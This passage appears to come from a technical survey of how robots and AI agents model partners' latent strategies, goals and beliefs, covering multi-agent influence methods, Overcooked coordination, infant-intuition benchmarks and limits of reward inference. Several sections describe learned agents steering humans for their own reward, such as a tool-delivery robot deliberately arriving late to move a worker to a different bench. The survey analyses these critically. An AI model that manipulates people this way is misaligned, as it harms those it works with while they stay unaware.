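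$$\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}R(s_t,z^i)\Big].$$

The last part gives the robot a reason to influence its partner, even though the objective contains no bonus for influence. The robot's actions in one encounter affect the partner's strategy in the next, and some strategies earn the robot more than others. Xie and colleagues also trained a "no influence" variant, which has the same encoder and decoder but maximises only the return of the current encounter.

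### A trapped target and a steered opponent

The clearest simulated example is a game of chase. A hidden target sits on a circle, and the robot starts off-centre and tries to get close to it. Between rounds the target moves 0.2 radians, clockwise if the robot ended the round inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. The "no influence" variant learned to head straight for the target. The full version learned to stop short in some rounds and overshoot in others, which kept the target swinging back and forth near the robot's starting point. The robot then missed slightly but had less far to travel, and earned more reward overall.

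The robot's average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for a robot that knew the target's position and about −5 for reinforcement learning without a latent strategy. The reward fell to −1.72 when random variation in the target's steps was as large as the steps themselves. It fell to −4.49, hardly better than the reward without a latent strategy, when the target reacted to the last 11 rounds instead of just the last one. In the other simulations, a landing task and two driving tasks, every partner strategy was equally good for the robot, so it had nothing to gain by influencing its partner.

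Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the blocker had last been. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots. One trained with ordinary reinforcement learning stopped 44% by guarding one half of the table, and one trained with LILI stopped 91%. The blocker also got a bonus for stopping shots on the left. With LILI, the striker aimed left 41% of the time, compared with about a third for the "no influence" variant. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so no blocker could have made it aim left more than 50% of the time.

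Only the "no influence" variant played against a person. It stopped 29 of 40 shots by one expert, compared with 18 of 40 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The full version had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when a person's shots were less precise. The experiment gives some evidence that a latent strategy helps against a human opponent, but none that LILI can influence one.

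### Holding a partner to one strategy

A partner who keeps changing strategy is hard to learn about. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore reward the robot for keeping its partner's strategy the same. Their method, SILI, maximises

$$R_{\text{total}}=(1-\beta)\,R_{\text{task}}-\beta\,d(z^j,z^{j-1}),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the partner's predicted strategies in consecutive encounters, and $\beta$ sets the importance of stability.

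This kind of influence can help both sides. When a volleyball lands between two teammates, one can step back to show that the other should take it. In a simulated driving task, a robot that moved into the left lane early enough taught the slower driver to move right in the next round. SILI was the only method tested that learned to avoid every collision. In all seven simulated tasks, its reward was about the same as or higher than that of a robot that knew the partner's strategy. Wang and colleagues did not test SILI with people.

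They also state when stabilising should not reduce the robot's long-run reward. The robot must be able to hold its partner to some strategy $z^k$ with $V^*(s_1,z^k)\ge V^*(s_1,z)$ for every other strategy $z$. Because $V^*$ is the robot's value, a strategy can meet this condition and still be the worst one for the partner.

### Partners who change how they adapt

LILI and SILI assume that all partners follow the same rule $f$ when they change strategy. People don't. If a robot has just picked a green block, a cooperative partner may pick green next and a competitive one may avoid it. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, addressed this by training with a set of different partners. In the extended version, *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), a second vector $p$ represents the partner's rule. An encoder infers it from the last four strategies,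 and the prediction becomes

$$z^{i+1}=\phi(p,z^i,\tau^i).$$

The policy also receives the uncertainty of these predictions, so it can play safe when it does not know what the partner will do.

In simulations where the partner's rule changed after 1% of rounds, RILI did about as well as a robot that knew the partner's strategy. LILI and SILI did little better than a robot without a latent strategy. After meeting about 300 partners, RILI could still coordinate with the first five. Its performance dropped when partners followed new rules that people had suggested in an online survey, but recovered over 1,000 rounds of further learning.

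Parekh and Losey then tested it with people. In a game of tag, 22 participants chose where to hide on a circle, and the robot had to learn from scratch how to find them. Over 15,000 rounds, RILI caught them 37% more often than LILI did. The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, and by the end RILI had led people to hide there significantly more often than LILI had. This influence worked against the participants' aim of getting away.

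Both differences are less certain than the reported $p<0.001$ suggests. The test statistics had absolute values of 12.8 and 6.2, but with 22 participants as the units, this statistic cannot exceed about 4.1, so the test must have used individual rounds, which are not independent. Each algorithm also had only one training run, in which it carried what it had learned from one participant to the next.

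In the second study, 11 people and a robot arm each picked one of five coloured blocks per round, and the robot earned more the closer its choice was to the person's. The robot practised with simulated partners before playing 30 rounds with each person. RILI matched the person's choice more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 participants. LILI picked the middle block 86.7% of the time, which is a safe choice for a robot that cannot predict its partner. Two participants who tried to cooperate adapted to the robot by picking the middle block as well.

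### Generating partners in Overcooked

In Overcooked, both cooks share one score, so they aren't in open conflict like players in a game of tag. Cooperation is difficult because a trained cook will meet people who play unlike any partner it has practised with. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents GAMMA, a method that uses a latent strategy to create more practice partners.

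An encoder compresses a player's behaviour into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers, and a decoder learns to predict the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. The trained decoder can then serve as the cook's practice partner. Before each game, the program draws a random $z$, and the decoder plays in the corresponding style. Vectors between those of known players produce new styles. If a few recordings of human games are available, the program can encode them, average the resulting vectors, and draw partners from a normal distribution around that average $\bar z$, so the cook practises mostly with partners that resemble people.

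The researchers had 80 people play one-minute games with different trained cooks in two kitchens. The table gives the average scores when cooks practised directly with the original partners and when they practised with generated ones.

| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Generated | Multi-strategy Counter: direct | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents trained with copies of themselves | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
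| Agents trained to be varied | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Recorded human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Varied agents and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Generated partners helped most when the original ones were poor. The increase from 76.2 to 81.1 was not significant, and neither was the decrease from 85.3 to 77.5. The combination in the last row beat the best direct method by 20% in the first kitchen and by 9% in the second, where the difference was again not significant. (The paper's text gives 60% and 43%, which do not fit its own scores.)

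The generator also reproduces gaps in its training population. The second kitchen allows tomato soup as well as onion soup, but one population of simulated agents never learned to use tomatoes. A generator trained on that population produced no partners who used them, and the resulting cook scored only 34.7.

During a game, Liang and colleagues' cook adapts to its partner using its own recurrent memory, without an estimate of the partner's $z$. A version that received the estimate learned faster at first but then got worse because it overfitted to the encoder. The human study therefore shows the value of a latent space for generating partners, but provides little evidence about inferring the current human partner's strategy.

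*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) extends both uses by adding an adversary that searches the generator for partners with whom the cook does badly. Every partner has to come from the generator, so the adversary cannot just pick one that sabotages the game. The resulting cook outperformed cooks trained with earlier methods, both with simulated partners and with people.

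*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) groups the latent vectors into clusters and infers the partner's cluster during the game. A version with a static belief could not recover when the partner changed strategy, because the earlier evidence had made it too certain. In the corridor, an observer that has seen 20 steps left needs 20 steps right to return to even odds. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) instead uses online regret minimisation, which keeps adjusting the choice of strategy according to how well the alternatives would have done. The paper also reports better results than earlier methods in a study with people.

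### Choosing among specialists

A single cook that practises with many partners may settle on one style that works tolerably with all of them. Ni and colleagues train several specialists instead and use theory-of-mind networks to choose among them. They start with pairs of agents that learned to play together, and measure how similar two pairs $A$ and $B$ are by swapping partners:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)},$$

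where $J$ is a team's score. If each original pair earns 100 and the swapped teams earn 40 and 20, the similarity is 0.3. A clustering algorithm groups similar pairs, and one specialist learns to play with each group.

Each group also gets its own theory-of-mind network, which predicts which of 44 possible intentions the partner currently has. A general network learns from all groups together. During a game, the program compares each group network's predictions with the general network's and selects the specialist for the group with the closest match. If the general network predicts an unusual partner's intentions poorly, the program can select the wrong specialist.

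With 10 training agents and 10 new simulated partners, the method matched or beat a single generalist in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. Its advantage grew with the number of training agents. Replacing the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions reduced the score only a little, so most of the benefit came from recognising a familiar pattern of behaviour, whether it was represented as intentions or as basic actions. Ni and colleagues did not test the method with people.

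### What the latent strategy leaves out

LILI's decoder predicts only the robot's own states and rewards. If two drivers brake in the same way when the autonomous car cuts in, and react in the same way the next day, the robot's experience is identical even if one driver is frightened and the other doesn't mind. Any given latent vector then has the same loss for both drivers, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent the difference between them. RILI's decoder is even narrower because it reconstructs only the robot's rewards.

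GAMMA's latent vector has to predict the partner's actions, so it can also capture habits and skills that don't affect the score. It captures the partner's preferences only as far as they show in behaviour. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tests whether a trained cook models its partner by having it predict the next state of the kitchen and inferring the partner's expected move from the change in position. This is a sensible test of forecasting, but a cook could pass it without representing what its partner wants.

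Even a shared score may not reflect everything that matters to the partner. People can make up for a bad partner by doing the work themselves, so Liang and colleagues asked players to rate the cooks. In the second kitchen, the cook that practised with partners generated from human games scored lower but was rated more favourably than the one that practised with a direct imitation of people.

### Steering a worker to another bench

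Suppose a robot brings tools every morning to a worker who uses one of two benches. The robot gets a reward of 1 for an on-time delivery to the near bench, 0.6 for one to the far bench because the trip is longer, and nothing for a late delivery. The worker stays at a bench if the tools arrive on time and moves to the other if they are late. The worker starts at the far bench.

A robot that maximises each day's reward is always punctual and receives 0.6 a day. With a discount of $\gamma=0.9$ per day, its total return is $0.6/(1-0.9)=6$. A robot that maximises the long-run return is late once, on purpose. It receives nothing that day and 1 on every later day, for a total of $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$. Being late once gives a higher return than always being punctual whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.6.

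Whether this is good for the worker depends on values that the robot never observes.

| Worker's value per day | Total if the robot is always punctual | Total if it is late once |
|---|---|---|
| Near bench 1, far bench 0.5 | 5 | 9 |
| Near bench 0.2, far bench 0.8 | 8 | 1.8 |

The first worker had never tried the better bench, and the robot's trick helps both the worker and the robot. The second worker loses more than three quarters of the value. In both cases the robot has the same experience, learns the same latent strategy and is late on the same day. A more accurate model of how the worker reacts would only make the robot steer the worker more reliably.

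A robot can also learn a person's goal by choosing actions that lead them into situations where their behaviour reveals it, as in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026). Knowing the goal may let the robot help a collaborator better, and it gives the robot an advantage over a competitor.

### Limiting the influence

The simplest safeguard is to train the robot only for the current encounter, as in LILI's "no influence" variant. This removes the incentive to be late in order to change tomorrow's behaviour. It also gives up the benefit to the first worker, who would stay at 5 instead of 9. The robot can still affect people by accident or steer them within a single encounter, for example by edging into a driver's lane.

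People's own adaptation offers some protection against a robot's influence. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) found that a common method for influencing people became less effective over repeated encounters, as people learned to anticipate the robot. But the researchers treated this as a problem to solve, and found that robots kept their influence longer when their actions were harder to anticipate.

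Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, warn that unregulated influence can harm people, and propose that robots model how their behaviour changes people over time. In studies with 11 people and a drone, and 20 people in a driving simulator, their approach maintained influence better than earlier methods over more than 25 encounters. They define influence as a change in a person's behaviour that increases the robot's reward. Their framework can therefore let the planner take long-term effects into account, but the planner will avoid harmful ones only if the reward penalises them. They also describe ways to measure influence, such as checking whether a person behaves differently when the robot is absent. This would detect that both workers had changed benches, but not which of them was worse off.

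Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, make the trade-off explicit. Their autonomous car tracks how assertive or defensive the other driver believes it to be, and minimises a cost that includes

$$C_{\text{belief}}=\beta\,C_{\text{infl}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}.$$

The first term penalises the car for seeming easy to exploit, and the second for being unpredictable. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them, from only trust at $\beta=0$ to only influence at $\beta=1$. In a user study, the car merged about as successfully as cars that relied on unpredictable behaviour, and people trusted it significantly more. However, the trust term rewards transparency, and a car can be transparent while still pushing in, if it makes clear that it will. In a demonstration with real vehicles, the human driver gave way throughout ten successive merges.

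Parekh and Losey offer a mathematical guarantee for new partners. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability $1-\delta$ the robot's average cost over the whole population of partners is at most

$$C_{\text{seen}}+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $C_{\text{seen}}$ is its average cost with the $N$ partners it has met, and the KL term measures how far the learned distribution over latent variables has moved from the prior. For 40 partners and 95% confidence, the margin is at least 0.26. The bound holds only for partners from the same population, and the cost is the negative of the robot's reward. A robot that moved every worker to the near bench would satisfy it easily, including with workers who were better off at the far one.

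The robot would treat the two workers differently only if its objective included an estimate of what each worker values. Sagheb and colleagues note that many game-theoretic methods plan with the person's reward function, but assume the robot already knows it or can estimate it in advance. The robot with the tools has only seen the worker change benches after a late delivery, which both workers do, so it cannot use this behaviour to distinguish them.

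## From simulated agents to real people

Two workers who behave alike are hard for any observer to tell apart. An observer that has learned only from simulated agents may also infer the wrong reason for a person's action, because people can do the same thing as a simulated agent for a different reason.

### How people differ from the training agents

Suppose a household robot has learned from simulated residents, who open cupboards only to fetch something. It then watches a real resident walk into the kitchen, open a cupboard and leave empty-handed. The resident may have been checking what to buy, forgotten what they came for, thought the cups were in that cupboard, or left because the robot was in the way.

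Let $g$ be the person's goal, $b$ their beliefs about the kitchen, and $o$ what the observer itself is doing. After a history $h$, the probability of the next action $a$ is

$$P(a\mid h,o)=\sum_{g,b}P(g,b\mid h,o)\,\pi(a\mid g,b,o).$$

No simulated resident had the goal of checking what to buy, so the sum does not include it. Forgetfulness belongs in the planner behind $\pi$, and the mistake about the cups belongs in the belief $b$. The simulated residents live alone, so nothing in the simulator corresponds to the robot's presence, $o$.

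The useful response differs too. A resident making a shopping list needs no help, one who has forgotten something needs a reminder, and one looking for cups needs to know where they are. If the robot is in the way, it should move. Researchers would also need different data to measure each difference.

| Difference | Resident in the kitchen | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Checking what to buy | Let people choose their own tasks, and ask them afterwards |
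| Planning errors | Forgot what they came for | Record people doing tasks with known goals |
| Beliefs | Thought the cups were there | Control what each person has seen |
| Reaction to the observer | Left because of the robot | Record the same people with and without the robot |

Mao and colleagues report a view that neural networks can implicitly capture people's irrationality, because they map behaviour to mental states without assuming a rational planner. But a network can learn only the kinds of irrationality in its training data, and the perfect planners in ToMnet's first gridworld showed no irrationality.

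A network that learned from real people can still be misled by how people react to the observer if the people it learned from worked alone. Suppose that 90% of people who are setting a table fetch a plate in the next minute, compared with 10% of people doing another chore. When the observer sets off for the plates to help, 90% of the people setting the table leave the plates to it. Suppose also that the two chores were equally likely to begin with. If someone doesn't fetch a plate, an observer that learned from people working alone lowers the probability of table-setting from 50% to 10%. The probability should stay at 50%, because people doing either chore are now equally likely to leave the plates alone.

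### People acting out scripts

NOPA's trial with ten people and the Overcooked user studies measured team performance, which can be good even when the predictions are poor. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead compared predictions with what people did.

Their method, ROTE, starts from the idea that much everyday behaviour follows a script. When someone steps onto a pedestrian crossing, an onlooker can predict that they will walk to the other side without knowing where they are going. ROTE represents such scripts as short computer programs:

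1. A language model reads the observed states and actions and writes many Python programs that could have produced them. Each program has a few internal states, such as "moving left" and "moving right", and rules for switching between them.
2. Each program $\lambda$ gets a prior, which is the probability that the language model assigned to its text.
3. The system runs each program on the observed situations and multiplies its prior by the likelihood of the observed actions:
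$$P(\lambda\mid h)\propto P_{\text{LM}}(\lambda)\prod_i p(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda).$$
Here $o_i$ is the situation at step $i$. The action that the program would take has probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the other actions share $\varepsilon$ equally.
4. The system predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the most probable programs. It can also replace poor programs with newly written ones.

Suppose a person in a gridworld can take six possible actions. They step left four times, reach a wall and then step right. One program patrols from wall to wall and predicts all five actions. Another heads for a block by the wall and predicts the four steps left, but then predicts picking up the block. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the five actions have a probability of $0.9^5\approx0.59$ under the first program and $0.9^4\times0.02\approx0.013$ under the second. If both programs have the same prior, the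 patrol program has a posterior probability of 98%.

This use of Bayes' rule is flawed because it counts the observed actions twice. The language model has already read them when it writes the programs, so they influence both the prior and the likelihood. This will tend to make the posterior too confident. Jha and colleagues measured accuracy, which would not reveal the problem because it depends only on the top-ranked action.

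The test world was a 10-by-10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. The researchers wrote ten scripts, such as patrolling the outer wall clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner, and recorded 100 simulated trajectories for each. Ten people then acted out their own interpretation of every script without seeing its code. Each person took 30 actions per script, for a total of 3,000 actions across the group.

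The researchers compared ROTE with three other methods. The first was a behaviour-cloning network, which learns to imitate recorded actions. It was similar to ToMnet and had trained on 900 of the simulated trajectories. The second was AutoToM, the system that uses a language model for inverse planning. The third, and simplest, was to ask a language model directly for the next action.

The table shows how often each method predicted the right action over about ten steps. Each figure is the method's best result across three small language models. Choosing at random among the six actions would be right 17% of the time.

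| Method | Simulated agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2% | 32.9% |
| Language model alone | 34.0% | 17.6% |
| AutoToM | 20.2% | 15.6% |

ROTE was also significantly more accurate than the behaviour-cloning network at predicting people, both for the next action ($p<0.05$) and over several steps ($p<0.01$).

### Why people were harder to predict

ROTE had not trained on the simulated agents, so such training cannot explain its drop from 52.2% to 32.9%. But its language model was instructed to assume that the agent follows fixed rules, which is exactly true of the simulated agents and only roughly true of people. People may also have been less consistent, which would make them harder for any observer to predict.

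Comparing ROTE with human predictors helps to separate these explanations. Jha and colleagues showed 25 other people the first 20 steps of a person's trajectory and asked them to predict the next five actions. They conclude that ROTE predicts a person's next action about as accurately as people do. Unlike ROTE, the human predictors had first seen three other trajectories by the same person.

The results also varied between scripts, which the average doesn't show. ROTE was better than the human predictors on repetitive scripts, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting someone who was patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. They could use information in that behaviour that ROTE missed, so at least some of ROTE's errors came from the method rather than from erratic players. An assistant would need this kind of information,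 because moving blocks to a corner is a goal it could help with.

The study gives less evidence about how well theory-of-mind networks transfer to people. The behaviour-cloning network was already significantly worse than ROTE on the simulated agents, and it was trained on only ten kinds of agent. Without a version trained on human games to compare it with, nobody can tell how much of its error on people came from training on simulations.

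The participants' tasks came from the same ten scripts that the network had trained on. Participants could see the whole grid and had no helper to react to. The test therefore mostly covers how people carry out a familiar task, and leaves out unfamiliar goals, hidden beliefs and reactions to the observer.

### Matching behaviour and matching judgements

The human predictors in this study, like ROTE, tried to predict what the player did next. Other studies use people's judgements as the prediction target. Baker and colleagues, for example, compared inverse planning with what participants thought a moving dot wanted.

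Matching human judgements and predicting human behaviour can conflict. Suppose 90 of 100 onlookers guess that a walker is heading for a café, but the walker goes into the bookshop next door. An observer that predicted the café would match most of the onlookers' judgements but get the walker's behaviour wrong. An assistant that has to open the right door needs to predict the behaviour. A robot that has to make its own movements easy to understand needs to predict what onlookers would guess, including their mistakes.

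### What infants expect

The best-known comparison between theory-of-mind networks and people concerns their judgements. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned experiments with infants into tests that can also be run on a network. The people in this comparison are observers, watching simple shapes that a program moves around a grid.

Each test begins with eight videos that establish a pattern. In the preference task, a shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. In one final video, the shape goes to its usual object in the new place, and in another it goes to the other object in the usual place. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. In a 1998 experiment, they looked longer when a hand reached for a new toy than when it reached to a new place for the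 usual one.

A network's surprise is its largest prediction error during the final video. It gets a pair right if its surprise is higher for the video that the designers consider unexpected, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The benchmark supplies 28,000 training episodes that show the elements of the tests separately. For example, some show agents choosing consistently between two objects right next to them, and others show agents walking around walls to a single object, but none shows an agent crossing the grid to a preferred object.

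Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks that, like ToMnet, summarise an agent's past episodes in an embedding. On the preference task, the two networks with recurrent layers scored 47.6% and 48.3%. They tended to predict that the agent would go to the closer object, whatever it had chosen before. The third network scored 26.3%, which is worse than guessing, because it had learned that the agent prefers a place.

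Behaviour cloning networks trained in simulation did better on *AGENT* (2021), a benchmark similar to BIB, than on BIB itself. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that this is because AGENT's test scenes differ less from its training scenes. AGENT also includes a version of ToMnet that represents objects and obstacles as a graph.

### What infants did

The designers' answers came from earlier experiments, so it was still unclear how infants would respond to these videos. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos over Zoom to 58 infants aged about 11 months (*Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, 2023). Between 47 and 49 infants contributed data to each of the six tasks.

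The infants showed the expected surprise in two of the six tasks. They looked longer when an agent went to a new object ($p=0.049$) and when an agent that had taken efficient paths took an unnecessary detour ($p=0.008$). In the other four tasks, looking times did not differ significantly between the two videos. These tasks tested, for example, whether infants treat a preference as belonging to a particular agent, and whether they expect an agent to fetch a key only when it needs one. Looking times may have been too noisy to show the infants' expectations, or the unfamiliar scenes may have confused the infants.

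Stojnić and colleagues then compared the average surprise of infants and networks on a common scale. The three networks typically differed from the infants by 0.30 to 0.49, depending on the network, compared with 0.14 for a baseline that gave every video the same score. Such a baseline can do well here because the infants' average reactions were weak in most tasks. The result still shows that the networks' strong expectations often differed from the infants'.

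It also changes what a high score on BIB means. A system that gets every pair right matches the designers' answers but differs from the infants, who showed no clear expectations in four of the tasks.

### Higher scores on the benchmark

Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, trained a transformer on the videos. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, used inverse planning. From the eight opening videos, their system infers each agent's preferences and $\beta$, which measures how reliably the agent chooses good actions. The last video counts as surprising if it sharply changes either estimate or if no explanation fits the agent's movements well.

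| Task | Three ToMnet-style networks | Video transformer | Inverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents prefer objects, not places | 26.3–48.3% | 82.1% | 99.7% |
| Preferences belong to one agent | 48.2–50.3% | 49.1% | 99.2% |
| Agents settle for another object if the favourite is out of reach | 74.0–81.6% | 89.8% | 99.7% |
| Efficient agents stay efficient | 95.3–99.5% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Inefficient agents may stay inefficient | 50.1–73.8% | 29.5% | 96.6% |
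| Agents use a key only when they need it | 67.0–79.9% | 92.6% | 98.5% |

The inverse planner has a large advantage because it receives the positions of agents, objects and walls directly instead of video. Its designers also built in the assumptions that the benchmark tests, including a separate set of preferences for each agent and a rule that removes unreachable objects from the possible goals. Its scores show how much the right assumptions help when the designer knows them, but people's goals and mistakes are harder to list in advance.

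Hein and Diepold found that their transformer matched the infants more closely than the earlier networks did. The clearest example is the task on which it scored lowest, at 29.5%. The benchmark's designers expected an observer to be less surprised by a detour from an agent that had taken detours before than from one that had not. The transformer was slightly more surprised by the agent that had, which lowered its score. But the infants did not clearly distinguish the two agents, so the transformer's response was closer to theirs than the expected response was.

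The transformer scored well because it had learned regularities of the training videos that happened to produce the right order of surprise in most pairs. In the training videos with a key, the key was always next to the agent. In 47% of the test cases, the transformer's prediction for the agent's first step included the position of the key, although the key was usually far away. It also often predicted that a barrier would vanish even when nobody had used the key.

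*Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes tasks from 2024 on which neural networks still had difficulty attributing goals.

### An observer based on human memory

A designer can also build assumptions about human thinking into the observer itself. Nguyen and Gonzalez (2020), in *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind*, did this with instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience. Their observer has no network to train. It stores each observed situation, action and outcome as an instance in memory, and recent or frequent instances are easier to recall. Apart from random noise, the activation of instance $i$ at time $t$ is

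$$A_i=\ln\sum_{t'}(t-t')^{-d},$$

where $t'$ runs over the times at which the instance occurred, and $d=0.5$ sets how fast memories fade. The probability of recalling an instance is proportional to $e^{A_i/\tau}$, with $\tau\approx0.35$. The value of an action is the average of its remembered outcomes, weighted by these probabilities, and the observer predicts the action with the highest value.

Suppose the observer remembers two outcomes of stepping left, a reward of 1 from one step ago and a reward of 0 from four steps ago. Their activations are 0 and −0.69, so the observer recalls them with probabilities of 88% and 12%. The value of stepping left is therefore 0.88, whereas a simple average would be 0.5.

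Nguyen and Gonzalez used standard values for $d$ and the noise, without tuning them to the task. In the four-object gridworld, the observer saw the full trajectories of 100 agents that had learned by trial and error. In new mazes, it predicted their next action correctly 51.5% of the time and the object they would consume 68.7% of the time. The researchers call this object the agent's goal. However, because the agents had not learned to act perfectly, the researchers counted whatever an agent consumed as correct, even if its favourite was a different object, so the 68.7% measures how well the observer predicts behaviour.

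The observer predicted agents with the same kind of memory as its own better than other agents. This is encouraging if people's memory works as the theory describes, but all three experiments used artificial agents. A test with people could compare the observer's predictions with what human players did, or with the predictions of human onlookers who watched the same episodes. Success in one comparison would not guarantee success in the other.

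### Broader simulations or human data

None of these studies settles how well a good theory-of-mind network transfers from artificial agents to people. Neither BIB nor Nguyen and Gonzalez's experiments include human actors, and the network that Jha and colleagues tested on people was already weak on simulated agents. Designers can broaden the simulated population, pretrain on simulations and then fine-tune on a little human data, or train on human data alone. A simple calculation shows when each option should help.

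In this example, an observer watches rescuers search a damaged building in a training exercise and estimates how often they go to the nearest unsearched room. The true figure for human rescuers is 60%. An observer with only human data uses the share it has seen. If it has learned from a broad simulation in which every share is equally common, it adds one imaginary choice of each kind, as in the coin example. If it has learned from a narrow simulation, its estimate starts at the simulated figure, which we assume counts for as much as 20 human choices. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points.

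| Training | 5 human choices | 100 human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Human data alone | 22 | 4.9 |
| Broad simulation, then human data | 16 | 4.8 |
| Narrow simulation at 70%, then human data | 9 | 4.4 |
| Narrow simulation at 90%, then human data | 24 | 6.5 |

With five choices, a narrow simulation that is 10 points off is very useful, while one that is 30 points off is worse than no simulation. The broad simulation is safer when the designer doesn't know how far off the narrow one is. With 100 choices, these options differ much less.

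The calculation assumes that all choices are independent. If a few rescuers with their own habits made all 100 choices, the data contain less information about rescuers in general. A test on further choices by the same rescuers would also overstate how well the observer predicts the choices of new rescuers. Jha and colleagues recorded 3,000 human actions, but from only ten people.

A broad population also lets the observer learn how each person differs from the rest. Suppose half of the agents in the corridor step towards their goal with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.6. After an unfamiliar agent takes three steps left, the probability that its goal is blue is 91%. If past episodes show that this agent took only 12 of 20 steps towards its goal, it probably belongs to the 0.6 group, and the figure falls to 81%. An observer trained only on the 0.8 group would still give 98.5%.

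Broader training data help only if they cover the right differences. Only 4,000 of BIB's training episodes include a key, and it is always next to the agent. More episodes of the same kind would not have taught the transformer that the key can be elsewhere. Wu and colleagues' training on contaminated data shows that adding noise deliberately can help with odd responses, but a designer has to think of each kind of variation first, whereas human data include variations that nobody thought of.

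Combining both sources can work better than using either alone, at least for producing practice partners. In Liang and colleagues' Overcooked study, the cooks that scored highest had practised with partners generated from both simulated agents and human games. Fine-tuning a network that infers goals is also difficult because recordings show what people did but not their goals or beliefs. Fine-tuning on recorded actions can therefore correct the network's forecasts without correcting its inferences about goals. Researchers can assign goals to participants, as Jha and colleagues did with their scripts, but the network then learns how people pursue assigned goals, which may differ from how they pursue their own.

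## Why predicting behaviour does not determine a reward

Suppose researchers solved the data problem and recorded millions of people pursuing goals of their own. A network trained on these recordings might predict new people almost perfectly, and its predictions could still leave open what those people want. The argument has four premises:

1. What a person does depends on their reward function, their beliefs and their planner together.
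2. Different combinations of the three can produce exactly the same behaviour.
3. A network that learns only to predict behaviour gets the same loss whichever of these combinations is the true one.
4. The combinations disagree about what would help the person.

If all four premises hold, accurate prediction alone doesn't justify a reward estimate. Hardly anyone disputes that behaviour has several causes, and the premise about the loss follows from the formula for log loss, which compares predictions only with what agents did. People disagree about how often different combinations of causes produce the same behaviour, and how much it matters when they do.

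### Past café A to café B

An office worker walks past café A every day to have lunch at café B. Perhaps they prefer B. Perhaps they prefer A but believe it has closed, because its blinds are always down. Or perhaps they prefer A, but started going to B while A was under renovation and kept going out of habit.

| | Prefers B | Prefers A, believes it has closed | Prefers A, goes to B from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
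| Ordinary day | B | B | B |
| Someone mentions that A is open | B | A | B |
| The office moves, so the worker needs a new route | B | B | A |
| Useful help | Reserve a table at B | Say that A is open | Ask before lunch whether they would like A today |

A network that has seen only ordinary days correctly predicts B in all three cases. The news about A would reveal the false belief, and the office move would reveal the habit.

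Without such evidence, an assistant has to rely on its prior. Suppose it can order lunch for the worker, who values a lunch from their preferred café at 1 and a lunch from the other café at 0.6. If the prior probability that the worker prefers B is 80%, ordering from B has an expected value of 0.92 and ordering from A has 0.68. If that probability is only 40%, A is the better choice, at 0.84 against 0.76. Observing another thousand lunches at B would not change these figures, because all three explanations predict those lunches equally well.

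*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same distribution of passive records but require different actions. Any procedure that uses only those records then has an error rate of at least one half in at least one of the worlds. For example, an assistant that orders from B with probability $q$ is right with probability $q$ if the worker prefers B and $1-q$ if they prefer A, and these can't both be above one half. The bound applies to the worse of the two worlds, so an assistant with a well-founded prior can do better on average. It also doesn't rule out learning preferences from other kinds of evidence.

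### Every reward function fits some planner

The café has three plausible explanations, but many more are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a planner as any function that turns a reward function into a policy, so it covers false beliefs as well as biases. They let the observer know the person's policy and environment perfectly, which means it already predicts every action. Their theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$ there is a planner $p$ with

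$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The proof pairs any reward function with a planner that ignores it and always outputs $\pi$. The hypothesis that a worker loves A and hates B but walks to B anyway therefore fits the data as well as any other.

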